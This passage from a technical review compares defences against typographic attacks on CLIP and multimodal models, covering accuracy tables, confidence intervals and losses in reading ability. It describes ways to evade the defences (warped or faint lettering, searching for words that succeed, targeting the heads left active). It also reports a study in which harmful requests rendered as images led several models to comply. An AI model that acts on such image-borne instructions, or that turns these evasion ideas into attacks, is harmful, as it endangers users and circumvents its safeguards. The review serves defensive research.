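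With text attribution as the score, muting the heads chosen using whole-layer dictionaries raised object accuracy by 14.4 points in ViT-B/16 and 17.6 in ViT-H/14, compared with 12.5 and 15.3 for per-head dictionaries. Per-head dictionaries matter mainly for the Clarity Score, whose correlation with the heads' effects in ViT-H/14 fell from 0.404 to 0.116 with a whole-layer dictionary.

With random directions, muting the heads with high text attribution raised average object accuracy by 16.5 points on RTA-100 and 19.3 on the generated text. With trained dictionaries, the gains were 15.6 and 18.9. Random directions also did better on PAINT but worse on Disentangling. Across the two papers, training a dictionary seems to bring no clear benefit, at least for this score.

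Results from language models support the same conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting point. The random versions scored 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, and the ordinary ones scored 0.72. Their interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 for the random versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A successful intervention on CLIP's heads is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary used for it has found the features CLIP uses.

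The per-head dictionaries do offer a way to choose heads without any added text, and the choice is reproducible. When Liu and colleagues retrained the ViT-B/16 dictionaries from two other random starting points, the clarity rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.989, and the selected heads didn't change.

### Repeated words and scrambled letters

The Clarity Score assumes that images with nothing in common except writing have dissimilar embeddings. But CLIP encodes the words in an image, so two images that contain the same word have more similar embeddings. If a feature's top images all show "SALE", the feature can look as coherent as one for ducks.

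Liu and colleagues measured this by adding different material to the same 2,500 images and ranking the heads again. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and the heads' actual effects. The last two columns use the same top images but compare them with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions.

| Added to the images | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | DINOv2, ViT-B/16 | DINOv2, ViT-H/14 |
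|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One word throughout | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| A hundred words | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.313 |

Using five different words across the images distorts the ranking more than using one. A single word on every image makes all the images more alike, whichever features they activate. With five words, a text feature can pick out the images that share its preferred word, so its score probably rises more than an object feature's. In ViT-H/14, the ranking with five words is uninformative. Comparing the images with DINOv2 avoids the problem, because a shared word doesn't make its embeddings similar in the same way.

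An attacker can't exploit this directly, since the model's owner chooses the images for scoring. But the owner could still run into it by accident. For example, a shop that scored the heads with its own product photographs might get a misleading ranking if many of the photographs showed the same brand name.

A different limitation of the text attribution score is that it ranks the heads almost the same way for scrambled letters as for real words. Misspelled attack words should therefore activate the same heads as correctly spelled ones. This limitation doesn't make the score worse for choosing heads, because the ranking from scrambled letters predicted the heads' effects slightly better than the ranking from real words (correlations of 0.622 versus 0.569 in ViT-B/16 and 0.385 versus 0.350 in ViT-H/14).

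Writing that hardly looks like text is more likely to get past the defence. Liu and colleagues name extreme warping, very low contrast and handwriting as plausible ways around it. They are too cautious about handwriting, since the defence clearly helps on the photograph sets, where the attack words are mostly handwritten. An attacker could also target the heads that the method leaves on. A word just legible enough to change the label might also evade the gate by keeping each head's output below its threshold. Neither paper tests attacks designed to do this.

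## Which defence lowers attack success most on the same tests?

No published test includes every defence. Most tests that compare several defences report object accuracy on attacked images but not how often the model gave the attack word, so the best defence in these comparisons is the one with the highest object accuracy. Which defence is best depends on the encoder, the kind of lettering and how researchers average their results.

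### Three defences on ViT-B/32

Azuma and Matsui compared plain CLIP with three defences on the same images.

| Defence | Clean images | Printed attack words | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Projection ("forget to spell") | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT (averaged weights) | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

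Of the three defences, PAINT does best on printed words and worst on photographs. Azuma and Matsui trained it, with α = 0.35, on words printed the same way as the test words. The prefix learned from the same kind of images, but its training could adjust only one vector, while PAINT's fine-tuning could adapt the whole image encoder to the look of the lettering. This may explain why more of the prefix's protection carries over to handwriting.

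If we count all 1,281 photographs together instead of weighting the three sets equally, the model classifies 773 objects correctly with the prefix, 770 with the projection, 691 with PAINT and 601 without a defence. The prefix and the projection therefore perform about equally well on photographs, and the prefix's advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 11 points higher than the projection's. On car models with printed words, the projection lowered object accuracy from 21.0% to 15.8%.

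Azuma and Matsui also average the last two columns, which puts the prefix ahead of PAINT, 54.4% to 52.5%. If the thirteen attacked datasets were weighted equally, PAINT would lead, 51.1% to 48.9%.

In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, MirrorCLIP's average object accuracy on photographs was about 4 points higher than the prefix's, and both started from nearly the same accuracy.

### Larger encoders

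Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with the prefix that they had trained for OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Dyslexify | 71.0% | 60.6% | 76.4% |

Dyslexify is more accurate on two of the three sets, and the prefix is 22 points more accurate on Disentangling. Which defence does better overall again depends on how the results are averaged. The prefix has the higher mean accuracy across the three sets, 72.3% to 69.3%, but Dyslexify classifies more photographs correctly in total, 903 to 850 out of 1,290. The prefix may lead on Disentangling only because it works well against a few of that set's eight attack words.

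In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published averages over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The last two rows show their own label-free selections, and the last column uses the images edited with Qwen-Image-Edit.

| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
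| Dyslexify, new run | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Low-clarity heads muted | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| High text-attribution heads muted | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The label-free selections have the highest averages on three of the four attack sets, but most of their advantage comes from the three largest models. On ViT-L/14, neither of them leads on any attack set. Dyslexify leads on three, and the prefix leads on Disentangling.

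The prefix's results on Disentangling fall steadily with model size, from 84.4% in ViT-B/16 to 50.0% in ViT-bigG/14. On RTA-100, they vary between 58% and 68% without a clear trend. Defence rankings therefore don't transfer reliably from small encoders to large ones, or between photograph sets.

### One defence, three sets of results

Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify for both of their 2026 papers, the ECCV paper from July and the one from November. The table compares their RTA-100 results with the original results and with those from label-free selection by text attribution.

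| Model | Dyslexify, original | Dyslexify, July | Dyslexify, November | Text attribution, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.0% | 66.6% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 68.3% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 62.0% | 67.0% | 59.9% | 66.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 72.9% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Average | 68.5% | 67.0% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

The July and November figures agree for three models and differ for ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14. For ViT-g/14 on Disentangling, Dyslexify's object accuracy was 75.6% in July and 64.4% in November. The July run used only a small sample of images to score the heads. In November, Liu and colleagues attribute the baseline figures to released evaluation files in the note under the main table, but to a new run of the official code in the appendix.

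These differences are large enough to affect the ranking. Averaging the highest of the three Dyslexify figures for each model, which favours Dyslexify, gives 69.5%. The label-free selection is then only 1.3 points ahead, and it would be slightly behind if ViT-H/14 were excluded.

The undefended models' average on Disentangling also fell, from 51.3% in July to 45.6% in November, although the models were the same. This is apparently because the test used 180 photographs in July and 160 in November. The percentages for each month correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of those totals, and each model got 19 or 20 more answers right in July. The 20 extra photographs probably contain no attack word, because 20 objects with eight words each make exactly 160 attacked photographs.

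In the November paper, the results for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify still cover 180 photographs. If both defences got the 20 easy ones right, leaving those out would lower Defense-Prefix's average from 67.8% to about 64% and Dyslexify's from 63.7% to about 59%. Liu and colleagues' lead on this set is therefore probably larger than they report. On the PAINT photographs, the results cover 110 images for their methods and 103 for the other two, but this difference has no clear effect on the ranking.

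All three teams conclude that their own method is the best overall. Researchers know how to tune their own method and often run the others with default settings or less data, which can favour their own even without bad faith. For example, Hufe and colleagues trained the prefix for six passes in batches of 64, while Azuma and Matsui used ten passes and batches of 512. The prefix that Hufe and colleagues trained for ViT-L got 149 of the 180 Disentangling photographs right, and the one in Liu and colleagues' comparison got 139.

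Lu and colleagues, who developed neither defence, tested Dyslexify and the prefix on the same attacked images. Dyslexify raised object accuracy by 27.6 points, to 64.8%, while the prefix raised it by 15.2 points. Dyslexify also corrected more of the errors caused by the attack (57.9% compared with 39.3%) and introduced fewer new ones. But they ran Dyslexify on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and the prefix on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the encoder may account for part of the difference. On SceneTAP, the collection with text planned to suit the scene, the two gains were almost equal, at 14.7 and 14.8 points.

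### How many photographs make a real lead?

A different sample of photographs would have given different percentages. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is unreliable for small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The paper recommends the Wilson interval as one alternative, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that it works well for right-or-wrong answers. For a share $\hat p$ of correct answers out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between

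$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Applied to the ViT-L results of Hufe and colleagues, the formula gives these intervals:

| Test set | Photographs | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 59.2–65.2% | 68.1–73.7% |
| Disentangling | 180 | 76.6–87.6% | 53.3–67.4% |
| PAINT photographs | 110 | 62.8–79.4% | 67.6–83.3% |

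With 110 photographs, each result is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The intervals for the PAINT photographs overlap widely, while those for the other two sets don't overlap.

Because both defences faced the same photographs, a sharper test is possible. It ignores every photograph that both got right or both got wrong. If the defences were equally good, each remaining photograph would be like a coin toss. Dyslexify's lead on the PAINT photographs is five images, and the clearest possible result behind it would be five tosses that all favour Dyslexify. The chance of five tosses agreeing in either direction is

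$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = 6.25\%$$

which is above the usual limit of 5%. A lead of five photographs therefore never passes this test, whatever the individual answers were. Six is the minimum, or 5.5 points on the PAINT photographs and 3.3 points on Disentangling.

A lead of six or more photographs could still be due to chance if the two defences disagree on many photographs. The published totals don't give the number of disagreements, but they do put an upper limit on it. On Disentangling, the prefix got at most 71 photographs right that Dyslexify got wrong, and in that case Dyslexify got 31 right that the prefix got wrong. If the defences were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 10,000 tests. The same worst-case calculation for Dyslexify's lead on RTA-100 gives less than one in 1,000, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

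Applying the test to the other comparisons gives the following results:

- On ViT-B/32, the three-photograph gap between the prefix and the projection is far too small to count. The prefix's lead of 82 photographs over PAINT survives even in the worst case.
- On RTA-100 with ViT-H/14, the label-free selection by text attribution leads the original Dyslexify result by 73 photographs, which also survives. With ViT-B/16 it leads by four, which doesn't.
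- On the PAINT photographs, the averages in the November paper are too close to rank Dyslexify and the two label-free selections.

All five models were tested on the same 110 photographs, so an unusually easy or hard photograph affects all five results, and their average is less certain than one from 550 separate photographs. Disentangling has a similar weakness because it uses about nine photographs of each object, so its true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests. The calculations also leave out variation between training runs.

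Liu and colleagues resampled the images to calculate intervals for their own gains. For low-clarity heads in ViT-L/14, the gain on the PAINT photographs is 6.4 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +15.5. The other 19 gains from this selection, across five models and four attack sets, remained statistically significant after correction for 20 tests. These intervals compare each protected model with the undefended one, so they don't show whether one defence beats another.

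### Finding the text and blurring it

A much simpler defence leaves CLIP unchanged. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues used PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, to locate writing in each image, then heavily blurred the area around it with a filter 51 pixels wide. The table gives object accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with overlaid words.

| Model | No defence | Text blurred | Dyslexify | Both |
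|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94% | 68.52% | 66.84% | 67.86% |
| ViT-L | 51.90% | 75.12% | 72.22% | 74.30% |
| ViT-H | 54.08% | 79.98% | 75.34% | 80.00% |
| ViT-G | 46.70% | 79.56% | 68.76% | 78.48% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90% | 80.84% | 78.64% | 80.52% |

Blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points. The test has 5,000 images, and every lead except ViT-B's holds under the worst-case calculation. Blurring changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

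Adding Dyslexify to blurring lowered accuracy in four models and made almost no difference in ViT-H. Even with blurring, accuracy stayed 3.7 to 5.8 points below the original models' clean accuracy. Most of these errors more likely came from the blur hiding part of the object than from words the detector had missed, because Dyslexify should have corrected some of the errors caused by missed words.

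Typed words in standard fonts are easy for a text detector to find, and Hufe and colleagues report no blurring results for the handwritten photographs. The blur also has to make the word illegible. Lu and colleagues tested changes to the attack text on two multimodal language models. Mild blurring and other changes that kept the words readable raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6% on average. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

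Hufe and colleagues reply that text detection adds work for every image, whereas Dyslexify needs only one search per model. This is correct, but the extra work may be small. Lu and colleagues located text with one of the PP-OCRv6 models, which have between 1.5 million and 34.5 million parameters, while the largest CLIP encoders have more than a billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to running time, though, and Hufe and colleagues give no timings for the detector.

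The search also takes almost seven hours for ViT-H, compared with 11 hours to train a prefix on the same processor. If detection took 10 milliseconds per image, an assumed figure, it would take as long as the search after 2.4 million images. Blurring would therefore take less time for a small archive, but Dyslexify would soon take less for a service that handles millions of images a day. The label-free method from July scores ViT-H's heads in 24 seconds, so it would take less time than blurring after about 2,400 images.

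They also argue that blurring reveals nothing about how CLIP reads. That is a good reason to study attention heads, but it doesn't help someone who only needs to protect a classifier. For that person, blurring is the better choice against overlaid text unless it takes too much compute to run.

### Attacks that respond to the defence

All these comparisons use attack words chosen without regard to the defence. Researchers normally also test a defence against attacks designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues say this isn't feasible for Dyslexify because text isn't differentiable. An attacker therefore has no gradient showing how to change a word to make it more effective.

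However, an attacker can search for misleading words without a gradient by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that succeed, as OpenAI's researchers did with CLIP in 2021. A fixed test measures one attempt per image, so its attack success rate can greatly understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each of ten different words had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some photographs are still classified correctly with nearly any word added, but the risk still rises with the number of attempts.

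A stricter test would run the same search against every protected model and count the images on which at least one candidate succeeds. Blurring would need this test too, because an attacker could look for lettering that the detector misses but CLIP still reads.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap more openly, describing their method as "a static defense against a static attack family" and saying that their evaluation leaves out some plausible attacks. None of the head-to-head tests included a search for new attacks after the defence was in place, so a method that ranks second on fixed photographs could still be the hardest to defeat.

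## How much of the ability to read is lost?

The comparisons so far measure only object-recognition accuracy. Reading is also useful, for instance when someone searches a photo archive for a shop sign or a book title, and a defence against typographic attacks may weaken it. Only two teams appear to have published word-recognition scores for the defended encoders: Hufe and colleagues for Dyslexify, and Materzyńska and colleagues for their projections.

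### Choosing a word from a list

Both teams used IIIT5K, a word-recognition test from 2012. Each of its 3,000 test images shows a single word cropped from a larger picture. CLIP can't write out what it reads, so the test is run as zero-shot classification, with the words on a list as the classes. Each image normally comes with a small list of 50 words and a medium list of 1,000, both of which include the correct one. Guessing is right 2% of the time with the small list and 0.1% with the medium one.

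A defence could stop an attack without lowering the model's score on reading cropped words. In an invented example, a defence lowers the similarity between a picture of an apple labelled "iPad" and the text "iPad" from 0.28 to 0.23, while the similarity to "apple" stays at 0.25. The model now names the object correctly. On a cropped picture of the word "iPad", the same defence might lower the similarity to "iPad" from 0.30 to 0.25. If every other word on the list scores 0.20 or less, the model still reads the word correctly, because the picture contains no object whose name could score higher. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show how much reading ability is left, which has to be measured separately.

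### Dyslexify's losses

Hufe and colleagues ran the test on all five of their OpenCLIP models before and after ablation. They published the scores after ablation and how far each score fell, which is enough to calculate the original scores and the share of each that was lost.

| Model | Small list | Share lost | Medium list | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.53% → 25.03% | 55% | 29.24% → 11.37% | 61% |
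| ViT-L | 65.77% → 35.50% | 46% | 35.77% → 15.30% | 57% |
| ViT-H | 63.50% → 51.27% | 19% | 34.97% → 26.40% | 25% |
| ViT-G | 65.10% → 51.40% | 21% | 37.30% → 27.27% | 27% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.84% → 54.47% | 27% | 45.07% → 29.40% | 35% |

ViT-B loses more than half of its reading accuracy and ViT-H about a fifth. All the models can still read to some extent, since even ViT-B's score with the medium list is over a hundred times chance. Every model loses a larger share of its accuracy with the medium list, probably because a longer list contains more words with similar spellings. A weakened encoder may still distinguish "hotel" from "river" but confuse "hotel" with "motel".

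Some models may lose more reading ability than others because their reading is spread over fewer heads. The number of heads removed doesn't explain the differences, since ViT-B lost more than half of its reading ability with 8 heads removed, while ViT-G lost only a fifth with 29 removed. When Liu and colleagues muted random late heads, the attack weakened on average only in ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, the two models that keep the most reading ability after ablation. With only five models, this match could be a coincidence, but we should expect it if the remaining heads still carry enough information about a word to pick it from a list.

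### What a point of robustness costs

The losses vary much more than the gains. The next table shows the points lost on the small list for each point of object accuracy gained under attack, first on ImageNet-100 with overlaid words and then on the RTA-100 photographs.

| Model | Gain, overlaid words | Reading points lost per point gained | Gain, RTA-100 | Reading points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
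| ViT-B | 19.9 | 1.53 | 12.0 | 2.54 |
| ViT-L | 20.3 | 1.49 | 16.6 | 1.82 |
| ViT-H | 21.3 | 0.58 | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| ViT-G | 22.1 | 0.62 | 12.0 | 1.14 |
| ViT-bigG | 16.7 | 1.22 | 11.9 | 1.71 |

Ablation protects ViT-B and ViT-H almost equally against overlaid words, but ViT-B loses more than two and a half times as much reading ability. If reading mistakes and object mistakes are equally harmful, and the reading tasks resemble the small-list test, ablating ViT-B is worthwhile only when the encoder receives at least three attacked images for every two reading tasks. For ViT-H, about three attacked images for every five reading tasks are enough.

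However, the ratio shouldn't decide which model to use. ViT-bigG has a worse ratio than ViT-H, but after ablation it has the highest reading accuracy of the five models and the highest object accuracy on images with overlaid words (78.6%), so it is the best choice on these two measures for users who can run a model that large. ViT-H is also a reasonable compromise, since after ablation it reads nearly as well as ViT-B does without ablation.

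Nobody has published the whole curve of how reading ability changes as more heads are muted. In ViT-H/14, muting just four heads gave more than half of the protection that Liu and colleagues obtained with fifteen. If reading declines steadily as heads are muted, stopping early could preserve much of it, and testing the model on IIIT5K after each step of the search would show where to stop. Dyslexify's stopping rules can't show this because they depend only on how well the model recognises objects, with and without attack words.

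### Reading after a projection

Materzyńska and colleagues used IIIT5K to test "learn to spell", the projection that keeps writing and discards objects. Their longer list contained all 1,772 different words in the test set.

| Embedding | 1,000 words | 1,772 words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, 512 dimensions | 69.43% | 63.00% |
| "Learn to spell", 128 dimensions | 67.67% | 63.20% |
| "Learn to spell", 64 dimensions | 64.56% | 61.17% |
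| 128 dimensions, without the penalty | 45.56% | 39.23% |
| 64 dimensions, without the penalty | 44.80% | 39.00% |

A quarter of the dimensions keeps 97% of the reading accuracy on the 1,000-word list, and an eighth keeps 93%. The improvement on the longer list is a difference of six images, which is too few to be meaningful. The team trained the projection on computer-drawn letters, so these results show that it also captures much of what CLIP uses to read words in photographs. The penalty that keeps the rows of the matrix perpendicular matters a great deal here, as it did for object recognition.

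Plain CLIP's score of 69% is far above the 29% inferred from Hufe and colleagues' figures for an undefended ViT-B with the medium list. The 69% is for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the 29% is for an OpenCLIP model, and the teams may also have worded the descriptions differently. The gap is larger than any loss from Dyslexify, so reading scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.

The team tested "forget to spell", the projection that serves as a defence, on drawn words, with about 20,000 possible spellings to choose from. They didn't test it on IIIT5K.

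| Task | Plain CLIP | "Forget to spell" | "Learn to spell", 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a drawn word to its spelling | 76.27% | 1.39% | 91.89% |
| Match a word printed on a photograph to its spelling | 62.57% | 0.18% | 90.30% |
| Match a photograph with a printed word to a drawing of that word | 98.87% | 9.14% | 99.55% |

Plain CLIP reads words less well when they are printed on a photograph, and "learn to spell" removes almost all of that difference. The object in the photograph evidently interferes with reading the word, much as the word interferes with recognising the object.

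"Forget to spell" destroys nearly all of the link between pictured words and their spelling. But some trace of the word survives, as the last row shows. The projected embedding of a photograph still matches the right drawing 9% of the time, compared with about once in 20,000 attempts by guessing. Comparisons between protected embeddings, such as searches for similar images, could therefore still depend slightly on writing.

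Erasing almost all reading at the output also gave little protection. The projection raised object accuracy by 7.6 points on ImageNet photographs with a printed word, but lowered reading accuracy on drawn words by 75 points. The reading tests differ, so this loss can't be compared exactly with Dyslexify's, but the projection clearly removes more reading without a larger gain in object accuracy on images with overlaid words. Adding word terms to the training reduced reading further but also slightly lowered object accuracy.

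The final version could barely read, but a printed word still lowered its accuracy by almost 10 points. Some of that loss probably comes from letters covering parts of the object, which removing the ability to read can't fix. These results favour acting earlier in the encoder, where a defence can weaken the word before the encoder combines it with the object. They don't prove that acting earlier is always better, because the projection and Dyslexify were also built for different encoders.

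### Defences without a reading score

No word-recognition results appear to exist for PAINT, Defense-Prefix or the suppression of sparse features. This lack of results matters most for PAINT, which changes the weights that reading depends on. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* reports that PAINT gains 41 points on real-world attacks. Ilharco and colleagues choose the mixing weight α by checking tasks the model should still perform, but their standard checks use only collections of objects, animals and food, so a patched model could lose much of its ability to read and still pass. Anyone who needs a model that can both resist attacks and read could add IIIT5K to the checks and lower α if the score falls too far.

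Joseph and colleagues set 495 text features to zero and checked the effect on clean ImageNet images, which hardly require reading. Some loss of reading ability is likely, since they chose features that respond to added words. The size of the loss is hard to guess because the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoder doesn't capture may still contain information about the letters.

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged, so without the prefix CLIP reads exactly as well as before. It is an open question how well CLIP would read if the prefix preceded every candidate word in a reading task. Its score would probably fall, since training moves each description away from images of the same words in writing.

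Neither of the 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues includes a reading test. In July they reported how often the model named the attack word, which measures whether the word or the object determined its answer. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, they acknowledged that muting text-reading heads "by design trades away legitimate text perception" and left measuring that loss to future work.

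Their gate, which mutes a head only when its output is unusually large, doesn't solve this problem, because it acts mostly on images with text, where reading might be needed. The heads respond to any script, even scrambled letters, so a street name or the label on a medicine bottle can trigger the gate just as an attack word can. On IIIT5K, where every image shows a word, a gated model would probably score little better than one whose heads are always muted. Liu and colleagues report that the gate causes a small loss of clean accuracy, but that figure measures only how well the model names objects.

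### Getting the ability back

Losing the ability to read matters less if the user can switch the defence off for tasks that involve reading. How easy that is depends on what the defence changes.

| Defence | How to read again | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | Leave the prefix out of the description | One more pass through the text encoder |
| Projection | Use the original embedding | None, if the user has stored it |
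| Muted heads | Run the affected layers with the heads on | Part of a pass through the image encoder |
| PAINT | Use the original weights | A full pass through a second image encoder |
| Blurred text | Use the original image | A full pass through the same encoder |

Defense-Prefix is the easiest to reverse because the user can include it in a query or leave it out without changing the stored embeddings.

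A projection is nearly as flexible if the archive keeps the original embeddings. For each image, it could store both the original 512 numbers and the 256 that remain after "forget to spell", or compute the 256 when needed with a single matrix multiplication. It could also apply "learn to spell" to the original embedding for reading tasks. An archive that stored only the 256 numbers couldn't recover the original, because the projection discards the other directions.

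Muting heads leaves the weights intact, so the same network can produce both a protected and an unprotected embedding. The two computations are identical up to the first muted head. Liu and colleagues mute heads only in the last fifth of the layers, so a second embedding would add about a fifth to the encoder's work. Dyslexify can mute heads in earlier layers, which would mean repeating more of the work.

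PAINT's patched weights are fixed once the user chooses α. The user can mix the weights again with a different α without further training, but doing this for every image would be impractical. The realistic option is to keep both encoders and store two embeddings per image, which doubles the work.

With any of these arrangements, someone still has to decide which version a task needs, and they can't decide from the image alone. For a photograph of a jar labelled "honey" that contains buttons, the protected embedding is the right one for identifying the contents, and the original is the right one for reading the label.

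## Does a protected encoder protect a multimodal language model?

A multimodal language model answers questions about an image by passing a vision encoder's output to a language model. Many of these models use CLIP's image encoder or a relative of it, but a defence that makes the encoder less responsive to writing may not protect them as it protects zero-shot classification, because they use different parts of the encoder's output. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares the class descriptions with an embedding made from the class token alone, whereas most multimodal models pass on the tokens of all the patches, including those that show the attack word.

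### How the word gets past a protected class token

Dyslexify stops the chosen heads from updating the class token but still lets them update the patches. This can protect CLIP because the class token starts out the same for every image and receives information about the attack word only through attention. A patch that shows part of the word already contains information about those letters before any head acts.

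Suppose an encoder divides a photograph of an apple into 256 patches, and a note with the word "iPad" covers 12 of them. With the reading heads muted, the class token may contain almost no information about the word, so CLIP classifies the image as "apple". A language model attached to the same encoder still receives the 12 patches with the letters. If it can read the word from those patches, the attack may succeed even though CLIP classifies the image correctly.

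Hufe and colleagues cite LLaVA, a family of open multimodal models, as an example of a system that uses patch tokens as well as the class token. They leave Dyslexify's effect on such systems to future work.

One extension sets a head's updates to zero for every token. Liu and colleagues do this because many multimodal models have no dedicated class token, which rules out attention reweighting. Zeroing the updates stops the head from passing information about the written word to other patches, but it can't remove what the text patches already contain, and the remaining heads and MLPs can still process the letters. It also changes all of the encoder output that the language model has learned to interpret, not just one token.

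Most of the other defences face similar obstacles. The learned projection and MirrorCLIP correct the final embedding, which a model that works from patch tokens doesn't use. PAINT alters the encoder's weights and so changes the patch tokens, but a language model trained with the old encoder might need further training to use the new tokens well.

### Is the encoder or the language model responsible?

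In the SCAM study, Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve multimodal models from 2024 and 2025. They showed each model a photograph and asked what it depicted, with the object and the attack word as the only options. The table gives some of the results, along with zero-shot classification results for the encoder that all the LLaVA models use. "7B" means about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, handwritten word visible |
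|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 (encoder alone) | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| LLaVA-Llama 3 8B | 98.09% | 39.50% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the encoder's weakness carries over to the multimodal model and that a larger language model can compensate for it. The LLaVA results clearly support the second conclusion. LLaVA models with the same type of encoder range from 39.50% to 84.85% accuracy under attack, and even the weakest does better than the encoder alone. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object in most of the attacked photographs, and accuracy depends heavily on how the language model uses that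 information.

A model's size only roughly predicts its performance. LLaVA 13B does no better than the 7B model, and Gemma 12B does worse than the 4B model, so in both families the improvement appears only at the largest size. The 7B and 8B LLaVA models differ by 19 points, though they are almost the same size. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached 71.01%, well below LLaVA 34B.

The evidence that the encoder causes the vulnerability is weaker. Gemma 3 uses an encoder from the SigLIP family, which is related to CLIP but generally resists these attacks better in zero-shot classification. One SigLIP model scored 81.40% on the attacked photographs, yet Gemma 12B did worse than LLaVA 13B, whose encoder is among the most vulnerable.

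Westerhoff and colleagues also tested the encoder's role by replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had ranked as safer, while keeping the language model, training data and training procedure the same. Robustness didn't clearly improve, and overall performance fell. The experiment was preliminary, but the result is unsurprising if an encoder's zero-shot score reflects what reaches its final embedding, while the language model uses its patch embeddings.

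Models with larger language models also did better on reading tests. Unlike the robustness CLIP gains from muting its reading heads, theirs evidently doesn't depend on being unable to read the note.

### Does similarity to the text predict success?

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, looked for a link between embeddings and attacks on multimodal models. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images of black text on a white background and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They then counted how often each model complied. Using two separate embedding models, they also measured the distance between the embedding of each image, **x**, and that of the same request as ordinary text, **w**:

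$$d = \left\lVert \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert} - \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert} \right\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})}$$

Across twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, models complied more often when this distance was smaller. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the pair of models.

Much of this relationship seems to come from text too small to read. Across the ten text sizes from 10 pixels upwards, the correlation between the published averages and the distance in JinaCLIP, one of the two embedding models, is −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral-Large-3 and +0.21 for GPT-4o. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is +0.80, the reverse of the reported pattern. Distance also does not explain some effects of altering the image. Rotating the text by 30 degrees cut Mistral's compliance from 74.5% to 37.7%, while a moderate blur, which increased the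 distance slightly more, lowered it only to 73.5%.

At legible sizes, compliance ranged from 6–8% for GPT-4o to 73–76% for Mistral. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the same requests when it received them as ordinary text. Models can therefore differ greatly in how they act on text they can read, and an encoder defence can't change that. Balakrishnan and colleagues also studied written instructions rather than words that compete with an object. They didn't edit any encoders, so their study doesn't show that editing one would stop an attack.

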